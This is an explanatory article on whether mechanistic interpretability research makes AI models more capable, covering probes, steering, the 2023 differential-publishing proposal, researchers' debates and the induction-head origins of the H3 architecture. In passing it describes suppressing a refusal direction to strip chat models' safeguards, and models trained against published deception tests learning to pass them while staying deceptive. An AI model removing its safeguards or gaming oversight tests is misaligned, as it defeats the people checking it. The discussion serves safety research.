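# Which Areas of Mechanistic Interpretability Are Most Likely to Make AI Models More Capable

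## What capability-enhancement risk means in mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but the resulting computations are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Many researchers hope that understanding these weights will make AI safer, for instance by helping them detect deception that a model's outputs do not reveal.

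Capability-enhancement risk is the chance that a finding or tool from mechanistic interpretability makes AI systems more capable, weighed against its effect on safety. When the research had another purpose, the gain in capability is called a capability externality. The risk arises because understanding how a model works also helps people build better ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with contributors from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, lists faster and better-trained models among the field's goals, along with monitoring and control.

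### Inside a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the list that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

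h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream, the running total after layer ℓ. Since every part only adds to this total, a researcher can split it into the contributions of the separate parts. This is one reason transformers suit this kind of study.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. The weights, unlike activations, normally stay fixed after training. An attention module contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head computes how relevant each earlier position in the text is to the current one, and moves a mix of information from those positions to the current one, weighted by relevance. The MLP then processes each position separately. Researchers associate it with transforming information and recalling facts.

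A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, often as a direction among its activations. Many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent only one. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Barez and colleagues treat the claim that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition.

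A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads complete repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. To find out which parts belong to a circuit, researchers swap activations between two runs of a model. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one part's activation from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that part carries information about the country. The test doesn't show which parts carry information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer must be a city.

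### The areas of research

Six areas of the field matter most for the question of capability.

In circuit analysis, a researcher picks a task that a model can do, finds the parts that matter for it by swaps like the one above, and tries to describe what each part does. The description often fits the model's average behaviour better than its behaviour on any single example. In small-model theory, researchers train a tiny network on a simple problem, or write a simplified mathematical model, and try to understand all of it. One small transformer learned to do addition on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a method no one had predicted and researchers recognised only afterwards.

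Model editing and steering both change what a model does. Editing changes a few of the weights so that the model answers differently about one fact and, ideally, the same as before about everything else. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

The remaining two areas provide ways to interpret a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect a property in the activations, so it can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary, and the researcher works out afterwards what the features mean.

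### One direction, two uses

The arithmetic does not support sorting these areas into harmless ones that read a model and risky ones that change it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) represents some feature, say flattery. A linear probe measures the strength of the feature by multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

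To steer the model towards flattery, a researcher adds a multiple of the same v to the activation. Adding 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), gives (3.8, 3.4), and the probe now reads

0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5.0

The reading rises by exactly 3 because v has length 1. So the direction from a trained linear probe is also a candidate for steering, and a steering direction can be used as a probe.

Even in this small example, the intervention can change features it was not aimed at. If a second feature lies along (1, 0), its reading rises from 2 to 3.8. Only features at right angles to v keep the same reading, and under superposition features cannot all be at right angles to one another. A higher reading also does not guarantee different behaviour. Probes detect correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal link to the output. A direction that works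 well for reading may therefore do nothing when added, so researchers have to test its effect by experiment.

This double use is already routine in real models. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers measure how far a model moves along such a vector during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data), and steer along it during that training to limit how much of the trait the model picks up. They also score the training data against the vector beforehand to flag examples that would teach the trait. These uses all serve safety, but a developer with a direction for careful reasoning, if a usable one exists, could use the same operations to select data that teach careful reasoning or to push a model towards it.

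### What counts as a gain in capability

Removing a model's safeguards is a serious danger, but it lets people misuse abilities the model already has rather than making it more capable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found a direction in the activations of several chat models that is causally important for refusing. Someone who can run and alter the model can suppress that direction and get answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse. Sharkey and colleagues cite this result, along with experiments in which a little further fine-tuning had the same effect, as evidence that refusal training "may be cheaply undone".

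Recent papers that discuss the risks of their own methods often have this misuse in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that interpretability tools could help remove safety mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this danger from capability enhancement. Its impact statement says that the method does not improve generative capabilities, but that someone might use such findings to modify safety-relevant circuits in models with public weights. A method can pose little of one risk and much of the other, so evidence about its effect on safeguards does not show whether it increases capability. The two risks can overlap, though. The first paper also mentions tools that make models better at deception, which is itself a capability.

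Gains in capability come in several kinds:

- A new ability lets the model do something that no prompt or setting could get it to do before.
- Elicitation gets the model to show an ability it already has.
- A lower cost gives the same performance for less computation, memory or data.
- Better reliability means that the model fails less often at what it can already do, or that its training breaks down less often.

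The distinction between giving a model a new ability and eliciting one it already has is the hardest to draw. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves models mainly by strengthening existing circuits. They also cite work in which fine-tuning hid an ability that simple changes could restore. If ordinary training often works this way, few gains from interpretability will count as new abilities in a strict sense.

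The other kinds still matter. If a user can now get a correct proof from a model that previously failed to give one, the user has a more capable tool, even if the ability was already latent in the weights. Cheaper computation matters too, because a developer can spend the savings on a larger model or a longer run. Elicitation is also directly useful for safety, because people who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release need to know what it can do when someone tries hard to draw them out.

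### Three paths from a finding to a stronger model

In 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that the field base decisions about publishing its work on the risk involved. They described three ways interpretability can contribute to AI capabilities.

The shortest route is a direct insight, where the interpretability work itself improves a model. A researcher might redesign part of a network to make it easier to understand and find that the new version also performs better. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. Their closest example was a modified activation function that made some neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

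An interpretability finding can also make models more capable indirectly, when someone else uses an idea from it to build a better architecture or training method. Hobbhahn and Chan give two examples, both papers on capability that drew on research into attention heads.

The third path is through tools that speed up model development but don't directly improve any model. A developer who can check whether a model has learned a particular concept, without waiting for a full round of testing, can try more versions of a training run in the same time.

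The paths differ in how much public evidence they leave. A direct insight appears in a paper with a measured improvement, and a motivating idea usually leaves at least a citation. A tool that speeds up work inside a company may leave no public trace, so the published record probably understates this path more than the others.

### Five questions for judging a case

A paper can report a better model and mention interpretability without showing that interpretability caused the improvement. Five questions help determine how strong the evidence is in each case.

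A finding's counterfactual contribution is what it added that would not have come anyway. Most advances in AI have come from broad ideas and much trial and error, without detailed understanding of what happens inside a network. Engineers may have been about to try the same change for other reasons, and researchers can add an interpretability result to a paper late, to explain something that already worked. A citation alone is therefore weak evidence that a finding contributed. Good evidence would be a design that follows from the mechanism the finding describes, and whose makers say they got it from there.

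A capability gain should be measured against an ordinary baseline, because a steered model may beat the same model without steering and still do worse than one with a better prompt. Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that the field has left out baselines from outside interpretability and evaluated its tools by its own standards. In early 2025, they judged that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform methods that don't use a model's internals. That judgement is more than a year old, so each newer result needs its own comparison.

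A capability gain in a small research model may not hold in large or deployed models. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not transfer to another model or setting, and that finding a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. A gain in a small model is therefore a reason to look further, and use in a commercial model is much stronger evidence. Companies publish selectively, so if no one has reported using a method in a leading model, the method may have failed at that scale, or a company may have used it without saying so.

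Halving the memory a model needs and enabling it to solve a new class of problems can both be described as improving capability, but they call for different degrees of concern. Identifying the kind of gain also helps prevent double counting, since a gain from elicitation may disappear once developers train the next model to show the ability by default.

Assessing capability-enhancement risk also requires considering the safety benefit of the same work, because otherwise almost any useful research would look risky. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* praises the field but notes that "there are tradeoffs here". One practical approach is to measure how much a method changes both general performance and a safety measure, such as success at detecting hidden backdoors, and compare the two changes. The safety benefit also needs evidence, since Barez and colleagues describe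 the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

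## The 2023 proposal to publish interpretability work according to its risk

In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a way to decide whether to publish mechanistic interpretability results that might help people build stronger models. Researchers should compare how easily a result advances alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with how much others could use it to advance capability. They would first share results with high capability potential with a small number of trusted people and organisations, and would share results with low potential with everyone. Hobbhahn and Chan called this differential publishing. Their proposal includes a rough ranking of types of research to help tell the two kinds of result apart.

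### The ranking and its reasons

Hobbhahn and Chan rank foundational insights about neural networks as the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in architecture or training. They rank detection techniques such as probing lower, because these usually have no major implications. They think projects that add evidence for an earlier finding, such as one that reports "we found another circuit", carry very little risk.

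They offered the ranking as an intuition, in a list of preliminary suggestions, and did not measure anything. They based it partly on the history of science, where many applications came from earlier basic research, as better medicine came from better biology, and they expected the same in machine learning. A developer who learns a general fact about transformers can use it in every later model, whereas a probe for one property mostly helps people who care about that property.

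Safety researchers want foundational insights because they help explain why models work, and the insights are risky for much the same reason. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of a prominent interpretability researcher's hopes, describes a future in which developers use this understanding to design and improve models deliberately, instead of trying many techniques to see what works. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that more capable models might be acceptable if they were also easier to understand. But they expected other developers to modify such models by trial and error and make them hard to understand again.

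The ranking sorts findings by how general and how new they are, so findings from the same area of research can rank differently. Another circuit of a familiar type would rank at the bottom, but circuit analysis also produced the work on induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated sequences, and two architecture papers named that work as a motivation. SAEs are hard to place for a similar reason. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a sparse coding scheme, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, was less likely to advance capability than an insight that let researchers decode overlapping features everywhere in a transformer. They did not rank steering or model editing.

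Some detection tools may be worth withholding even if they carry little capability risk. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers might train their models against published tests for deception. The models could then learn to pass those tests while remaining deceptive in ways the tests don't cover. This would weaken safety without making any model more capable, so it doesn't change the ranking.

### Four levels of publication

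Hobbhahn and Chan listed four ways to share a result, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. A private document goes to a small circle of people whom the researchers trust to keep it confidential.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI safety, is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment.
3. A public preprint reaches academics, who usually don't count blog posts as research.
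4. A conference paper brings the most recognition and has the widest and most mixed readership.

Researchers cannot always control how widely a result spreads. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, posted a social media thread about his work on grokking, in which a network learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. The thread went viral, and many academics learned of the work through it.

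Hobbhahn and Chan generally favoured publication. Alignment is probably hard, so many people need to work on it together, and publishing brings feedback, newcomers and academic legitimacy. But publication is irreversible, and most people in machine learning who read a widely shared paper will care more about capability than about alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advised researchers to be cautious by default and to ask someone more senior when unsure. They also told newcomers not to worry much about a first project, because it is very unlikely to do great harm.

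They argued that a few findings carry most of the impact, both good and bad. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. A small calculation shows how weak such a record is. Suppose that one finding in a hundred leads to a large gain in capability, and that findings are independent of one another. The chance that 20 publications in a row lead to no such gain is

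0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So a researcher would see no harm from 20 publications about four times in five, even if the rare harmful one did great damage. A few publishing decisions therefore matter far more than the rest, and past results help little in recognising them.

### Methods that cost performance

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their views and published the replies. One respondent, identified only as Richard, thought that publishing almost everything was clearly good. Others proposed different ways to judge the risk.

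Stephen Casper, a researcher who has criticised much of the field's safety work, doubted that mechanistic interpretability was the right category to worry about. Basic research anywhere in machine learning can have the same side effects, and types of interpretability research differ widely. He pointed out that many tools that make a network easier to understand also reduce its performance. His examples include training a network to keep different factors in separate parts, forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, and compression. He named model editing and some architectures as exceptions. He thought it might be especially important to publish methods that do reduce performance.

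One critic of attempts to make networks simpler by design estimated that useful levels of sparsity, in which most connections or activations are zero, make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient. A developer who wants the strongest possible model has no reason to accept that loss of efficiency.

But Casper's criterion applies mainly to methods that alter a network to make it interpretable. Probes and circuit studies don't change the network, so they don't reduce its performance, and the criterion can't be used to rank most of the field's areas against one another. Compression is also an awkward example, because a smaller network that works nearly as well takes less compute to run, and that is a gain in capability. And a researcher might learn something from a slow, simplified network that helps someone else improve a fast one. The criterion's exceptions are its most useful part,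 because they include model editing, which the 2023 ranking left out.

Casper also thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the result. Nanda agreed that choosing what to research matters more than choosing where to publish it. He suggested that researchers ask whether a result would directly help people working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He considered it too hard, and too paralysing, to track indirect effects such as someone building on a fundamental insight. His test therefore leaves out most of what Hobbhahn and Chan put at the top of their ranking.

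### Whether control makes a method safer

Kross wrote a 2023 essay on the dangers of interpretability for a contest about AI risk. It classed work as dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change that thinking, and as less dangerous if it is all or part of a steering mechanism. This reverses the usual intuition that reading a model is safer than changing it, but Kross agreed with Hobbhahn and Chan that anything that makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train is dangerous.

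Kross defines dangerous interpretability work as work that makes a system more capable without bringing it closer to human goals. A developer who understands a model better can get more out of it or use that understanding to guide the training of the next one. If the work also reveals a harmful pattern of thought, the developer may have no way to correct it. Kross compares this to sitting in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall, where a better estimate of the angle of impact doesn't help.

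Kross worked through the publishing options of an imaginary laboratory that does only interpretability research and can read everyone else's work. If it publishes nothing, no outside developer can use its results for safety. If it shares them with a few leading companies, those companies will probably use them to increase capability, whatever their intentions. If it publishes openly, every other developer can also use them to increase capability. Each outcome depends on the assumption that the results help people understand or improve models more than they help people control them.

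Kross and the 2023 ranking disagree about control. Kross treats the ability to change a model's thinking as progress on alignment, so a steering method has a safety benefit of its own. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the ability to steer or constrain a powerful system is itself a powerful capability, so effective alignment research is capability research almost by definition.

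The commenter's view fits better with what steering can do. Kross divides alignment into two problems, steering a model's thinking and deciding which values to steer it towards, and a steering method solves only the first. A developer can use the same method to steer a model towards higher programming scores. Barez and colleagues note that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it, and that editing methods can insert false information as easily as correct errors. Their examples concern misuse, but they show that the same method can serve different purposes.

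Kross's rule would hold if developers mainly lacked ways to change models safely, and if they used new methods mainly for that purpose. Otherwise, a steering method may have a large effect on both capability and safety, while a probe has a smaller effect on each. Steering would then carry more capability risk than probing, though possibly less once the safety benefits are counted. The distinction between steering and probing also doesn't always hold in practice, because the same direction in a model's activations can sometimes be used for both.

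The danger Kross described was mostly a prediction, with little evidence that reading alone was already harmful. Kross concedes in the same essay that interpretability work often seemed to go unused or to be of little use in practice, and gives no example of an interpretability finding that changed how a mainstream model was developed.

Nanda gave interpretability-assisted training as an example of research that could easily boost both capability and alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Interpretability could supply extra information about what happens inside the model as it learns. Nanda wanted researchers to practise this kind of training and find out what it takes to do it well. He worried that it might break the interpretability methods and make a model's failures harder to see. Unlike Kross,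 he did not assume that greater control makes a method safe, but he thought the safety benefit was large enough to justify the experiment.

### Whether anyone can sort the areas in advance

Lucius Bushnaq, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted, thought that interpretability had not increased capability because it was still very bad at explaining networks. He guessed that detecting deception properly would require understanding networks well enough to write by hand, without training, a language model about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That level of understanding would probably also bring very large capability gains. He argued that engineers found the current architectures mostly by guesswork, and that there is little sign these are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

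On this view, the more useful interpretability research is for safety, the more useful it is for capabilities. Bushnaq compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Some insights may help one goal slightly more than the other, but he doubted that anyone could tell which ones in advance. Researchers might find out only years after publication, once others had worked out how to use them.

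Hobbhahn and Chan thought something similar was likely, which is hard to reconcile with their own ranking. If the two kinds of usefulness were strictly proportional, every area would have the same ratio of risk to benefit. Ranking areas by risk would then be the same as ranking them by how much they explain, and withholding the riskiest results would mean withholding the most useful ones. Their ranking can help decide what to publish only if the two kinds of usefulness are not proportional in some cases.

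Strict proportionality can fail for finished methods. In another exchange in 2023, one participant argued that researchers can separate capability from safety by measuring a method's effect on both. A method that improves safety without changing general performance is a counterexample. But researchers can't measure a foundational insight this way until someone builds something with it. The measurement therefore works for detection tools, which few people consider risky, and not for the insights that most worry Hobbhahn, Chan and Bushnaq.

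The same participant challenged others to name one substantial advance in leading models that transparency research had decisively influenced, and said that such research had produced almost no capability gains. An opponent had argued that interpretability tools resemble the debugging tools that other fields of computing, such as graphics, depend on. Another opponent answered the challenge with an architecture whose developers had cited interpretability research. Chan later addressed such evidence in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about that architecture and an earlier one. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He added that each case gives little information because so few advances of any kind last, and that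 a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

The record as of 2023 therefore suggests that publishing interpretability work had done little harm up to then. As the calculation above shows, that record could not rule out a rare but large gain in capabilities later.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), gave a reason to expect even findings that could serve both capability and safety to benefit capability first: developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. If researchers learned how a network divides into modules, a developer could use that to skip unnecessary computation and would see the reduction at once. Someone who wanted better oversight would have no comparable number to improve. Segerie's example is the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. He wrote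 that its practical use was to make models run faster, not to detect deception. But he noted that the paper on faster models uses a very similar method without citing the logit lens, so it is weak evidence that interpretability caused the gain.

Segerie also argued that other methods would probably be better for anything people want to achieve with interpretability. If so, other methods should also be better for making models stronger. Someone made this point in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, arguing that pessimism about what the field can do for safety should extend to what it can do for capability. Segerie's two arguments are compatible only if most of the harm comes from future methods that work much better than those of 2023, and he did think that interpretability would become too hazardous to publish once it became useful.

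Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that basically all AI research is potentially harmful if it spreads, because building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and far more people, with far more resources, are working on building just any. Leake didn't try to sort results, since it is hard to know which ones will make things better.

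A commenter on the 2023 proposal had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that because so few people work on interpretability, publishing a result speeds up that field by a larger proportion than it speeds up work on capability. The greater difficulty of alignment does not settle the matter either. Another commenter pointed out that capability may be easier because there are many ways to increase it, in which case one more adds little, while if there are few ways to align a model, one that works could be very valuable. The decision to publish should depend on whether the finding gives capability researchers something they would otherwise have lacked, which cannot be determined from the sizes of the two groups.

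### Targeted and exploratory research

In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter also proposed judging research by the breadth of its search instead of by its area. The commenter said that Anthropic's researchers had tried to understand the transformer and its training in general, and that people who wanted stronger models had used the results. A smaller group had tried to understand the values that a model learns, and had developed activation additions, a form of steering. The commenter argued that a broad search turns up whatever is easiest to find, so if capability is easier than alignment, most of what it finds will help capability.

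The commenter therefore advised researchers to study models' values, or something else directly relevant to alignment. The work could still be ambitious and theoretical, but researchers should be able to predict roughly how it would be used, if at all, and that use should be for alignment. They could also publish only the parts relevant to the problem they set out to solve.

Another participant replied that this judges exploratory work by the wrong standard. The work aims to understand models as fully as possible, so it should not have to produce an alignment method along the way. The participant said critics should instead argue that this goal is impossible or useless, or that the work is not getting closer to it. Someone else added that targeted research is probably faster and cheaper for the problem it targets, but that exploratory research is more likely to help with problems nobody knew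 about. That is a serious consideration for safety, because the dangerous failure may be an unknown one.

The chosen example also weakens the advice. Activation additions came from research on values, but the method is not limited to values, and a project's aim does not restrict how others use its methods. The advice is more convincing for findings that are not methods, such as a description of how one model represents its goals.

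Even a narrow finding about a safety problem may have other uses. One commenter worried that someone might use studies of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, to give models more of it. Another asked what mechanistic interpretability would add there, since ordinary behavioural tests would probably give results more easily.

This disagreement has since divided the field. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, among them ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions that researchers can test on proxy tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a more recent post, argues that researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand the machine or improve a metric. One of its examples is a tool that answers questions about a model's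 activations. Such a tool may be useful without explaining any mechanism.

The choice of metric affects capability risk as much as the choice between the two goals does. A group that tries to raise the rate at which a monitor catches deception is doing targeted safety work, but if it uses the same methods to raise a model's general performance, it is doing capability research. Nanda feared in 2023 that work to raise general performance might become the most prestigious. He wanted the field to judge work by what it teaches people about models, not by whether it improves the models.

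### Keeping some results closed

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported interpretability research but expected its risk to grow as the field progressed. He guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capability, and that secrecy would hinder a field he wanted to grow. But if interpretability ever succeeded well enough to matter for safety, he expected it to produce serious capability gains first, so he thought researchers would need to start working in private before that point. He proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the capability frontier.

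Soares also said that people who want AI research kept private should focus on openly published research that aims directly to make AI more capable, long before they turn to interpretability.

His proposal depends on recognising the threshold in time. A commenter suggested that researchers stop publishing "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", and then work only with people who had signed a confidentiality agreement or promised secrecy. Researchers may well stop too late, after publishing work they cannot withdraw, or too early, losing outside criticism while their methods are still poor. The pressure to use interpretability may also grow without any breakthrough. Another commenter relayed the argument that trying out many architectures becomes more expensive as models grow, which could lead developers to turn to interpretability for ideas.

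Nobody in these discussions had a tested design for the trusted circle. When Chan's and Hobbhahn's readers asked how it would work outside a single organisation, its main defender offered only tentative ideas, such as a preprint site where researchers choose who reads their work, perhaps with legal agreements against using it to make models more capable.

Secrecy would probably do more harm to software than to ideas. A commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability consists partly of tools, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. Looking five years ahead, the commenter preferred a world where capability is six months further along but everyone can look into their models fairly easily to one where capability is six months behind and the tools don't exist. The commenter thus accepted that open tools will increase capability,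 but claimed that the benefits of wide access outweigh this. Whether that is right depends on how much open tools would speed up capability and how much safer people become when they can inspect their models, and no one has measured either.

Restrictions on publication also don't limit what researchers tell their colleagues. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues noted that private-sector research teams strongly influence the field. A company that employs both interpretability researchers and model developers can pass a finding from one to the other without publishing it. Two commenters on the 2023 proposal disagreed about how much this matters at Anthropic, though neither had evidence from inside the company. One guessed that its interpretability researchers felt pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues who were improving its models, while the other expected the team to choose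 its directions almost independently.

### Dual use in the 2026 review

Barez and colleagues favour openness. They describe interpretability methods as inherently dual-use, meaning that the same method can serve defenders and attackers. They see this as a problem of responsible deployment and evaluation, not a reason to restrict interpretability research. Openness lets outsiders check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. But they say researchers should weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, withhold them when the harm warrants it, and work with developers to fix failures in deployed models before describing them in public.

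Their argument addresses a different risk from the one Hobbhahn and Chan raised. The review sorts the risks of interpretability into false confidence, failure in deployment, exploitation by attackers, and resources taken from other safety work, but does not include a general gain in capability. It recommends using several independent safeguards, which may stop an attacker who has studied one of them but do not prevent a developer from using a published finding to build a stronger model. The benefits of outside scrutiny favour publication in both cases.

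The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite advice about the same paper. The 2023 ranking might treat a detailed account of the circuit that makes a deployed model refuse dangerous requests like any other circuit, with very little capability risk. Barez and colleagues consider it a leading example of work that researchers should hesitate to publish, because an attacker with access to the model could use it to write requests that do not activate the circuit.

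## Induction heads and the search for new architectures

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 proposal partly because of a new architecture called H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) had designed in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to pass tests modelled on induction heads. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that AI safety researchers on Twitter were concerned that H3 was a capability advance that had come from interpretability. Whether they were right depends on how much of H3's design follows from how induction heads work, and on what happened to the design afterwards.

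### How an induction head works

If B followed A earlier in a text and A comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. On the text A B C A, it works like this:

1. The first head copies into each position the token from the position before it. The position that holds B now also carries a label for A, and the position that holds C carries a label for B.
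2. At the second A, the second head compares the current token with the labels at earlier positions. The label for A matches, so the head attends to the position that holds B.
3. The second head copies the token it finds there, B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

Let xᵢ be the token at position i. The second head attends from position i to each earlier position j where xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢ, and copies xⱼ. Here i = 4 and x₄ = A. The only earlier A is x₁, so j = 2 and the head copies x₂ = B.

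An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the second head depends on labels that the first head writes. The rule works for any A and B, even random ones, so the circuit is a small algorithm, not a stored table of common word pairs. Because the circuit is hard to trace through the weights of a large model, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and make that token more likely to be predicted next.

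### Evidence that induction heads support learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured a broader version of it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability, so a model that makes good use of what it has already read should have a much lower loss on the 500th token.

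In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed. Since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, these models then gave a typical correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. The difference never grew much in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads.

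The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing repeats of the name "Dursley". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

But two things can appear together because a third caused both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Two of their experiments go further than timing. In one, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. Attention matches the current token against a key, a list of numbers computed for each earlier token, and they mixed each key with the key before it:

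k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. When s is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost the key for A, so the first head doesn't have to supply that label. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models. Small models made only of attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning without their induction heads. The team did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

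*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads from somewhat larger models, tested on artificial token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. The kind of matching that induction heads do is especially useful for predicting these sequences, so the result is weaker evidence about more abstract learning from a prompt.

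While this question was still open, Fu and colleagues chose the tests for their new architecture partly because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to pass those tests accounts for most in-context learning in transformers.

### From recall tests to H3

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with n², where n is the length of the text. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

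sᵢ = F·sᵢ₋₁ + G·uᵢ

sᵢ is the state after token i, and uᵢ is the input at that token. F and G are matrices that the model learns in training and applies unchanged at every position. Because the update is the same everywhere, a computer can process a whole training text of n tokens at once with a fast Fourier transform, in roughly n log n steps.

In 2022, state-space models did well on audio and time series but fell behind transformers on language. Fu and colleagues asked whether state-space models lacked some ability, or whether transformers had just had more tuning and better hardware support. They trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears within a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the input lists several pairs of keys and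 values and then repeats one of the keys, and the model must give that key's value. For example, the answer after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tasks and the perplexity of larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

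| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different places in the text. They designed H3 to supply both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes three signals from its input, Q, K and V. It then combines them as

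output = Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The shift is a state-space model that moves its contents along by one place at each token, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b]. The diagonal part is a second state-space model, which can hold information until the end of the text.

In the text "a 3 b 5 a", the right answer is 3. When the model reaches the 3, the shift still holds the previous token, a. Multiplying by V therefore puts the 3 into the part of the memory for the key a. The diagonal part keeps it there while the model reads b and 5. When a comes up again, multiplying by Q selects that part of the memory, and the layer outputs 3.

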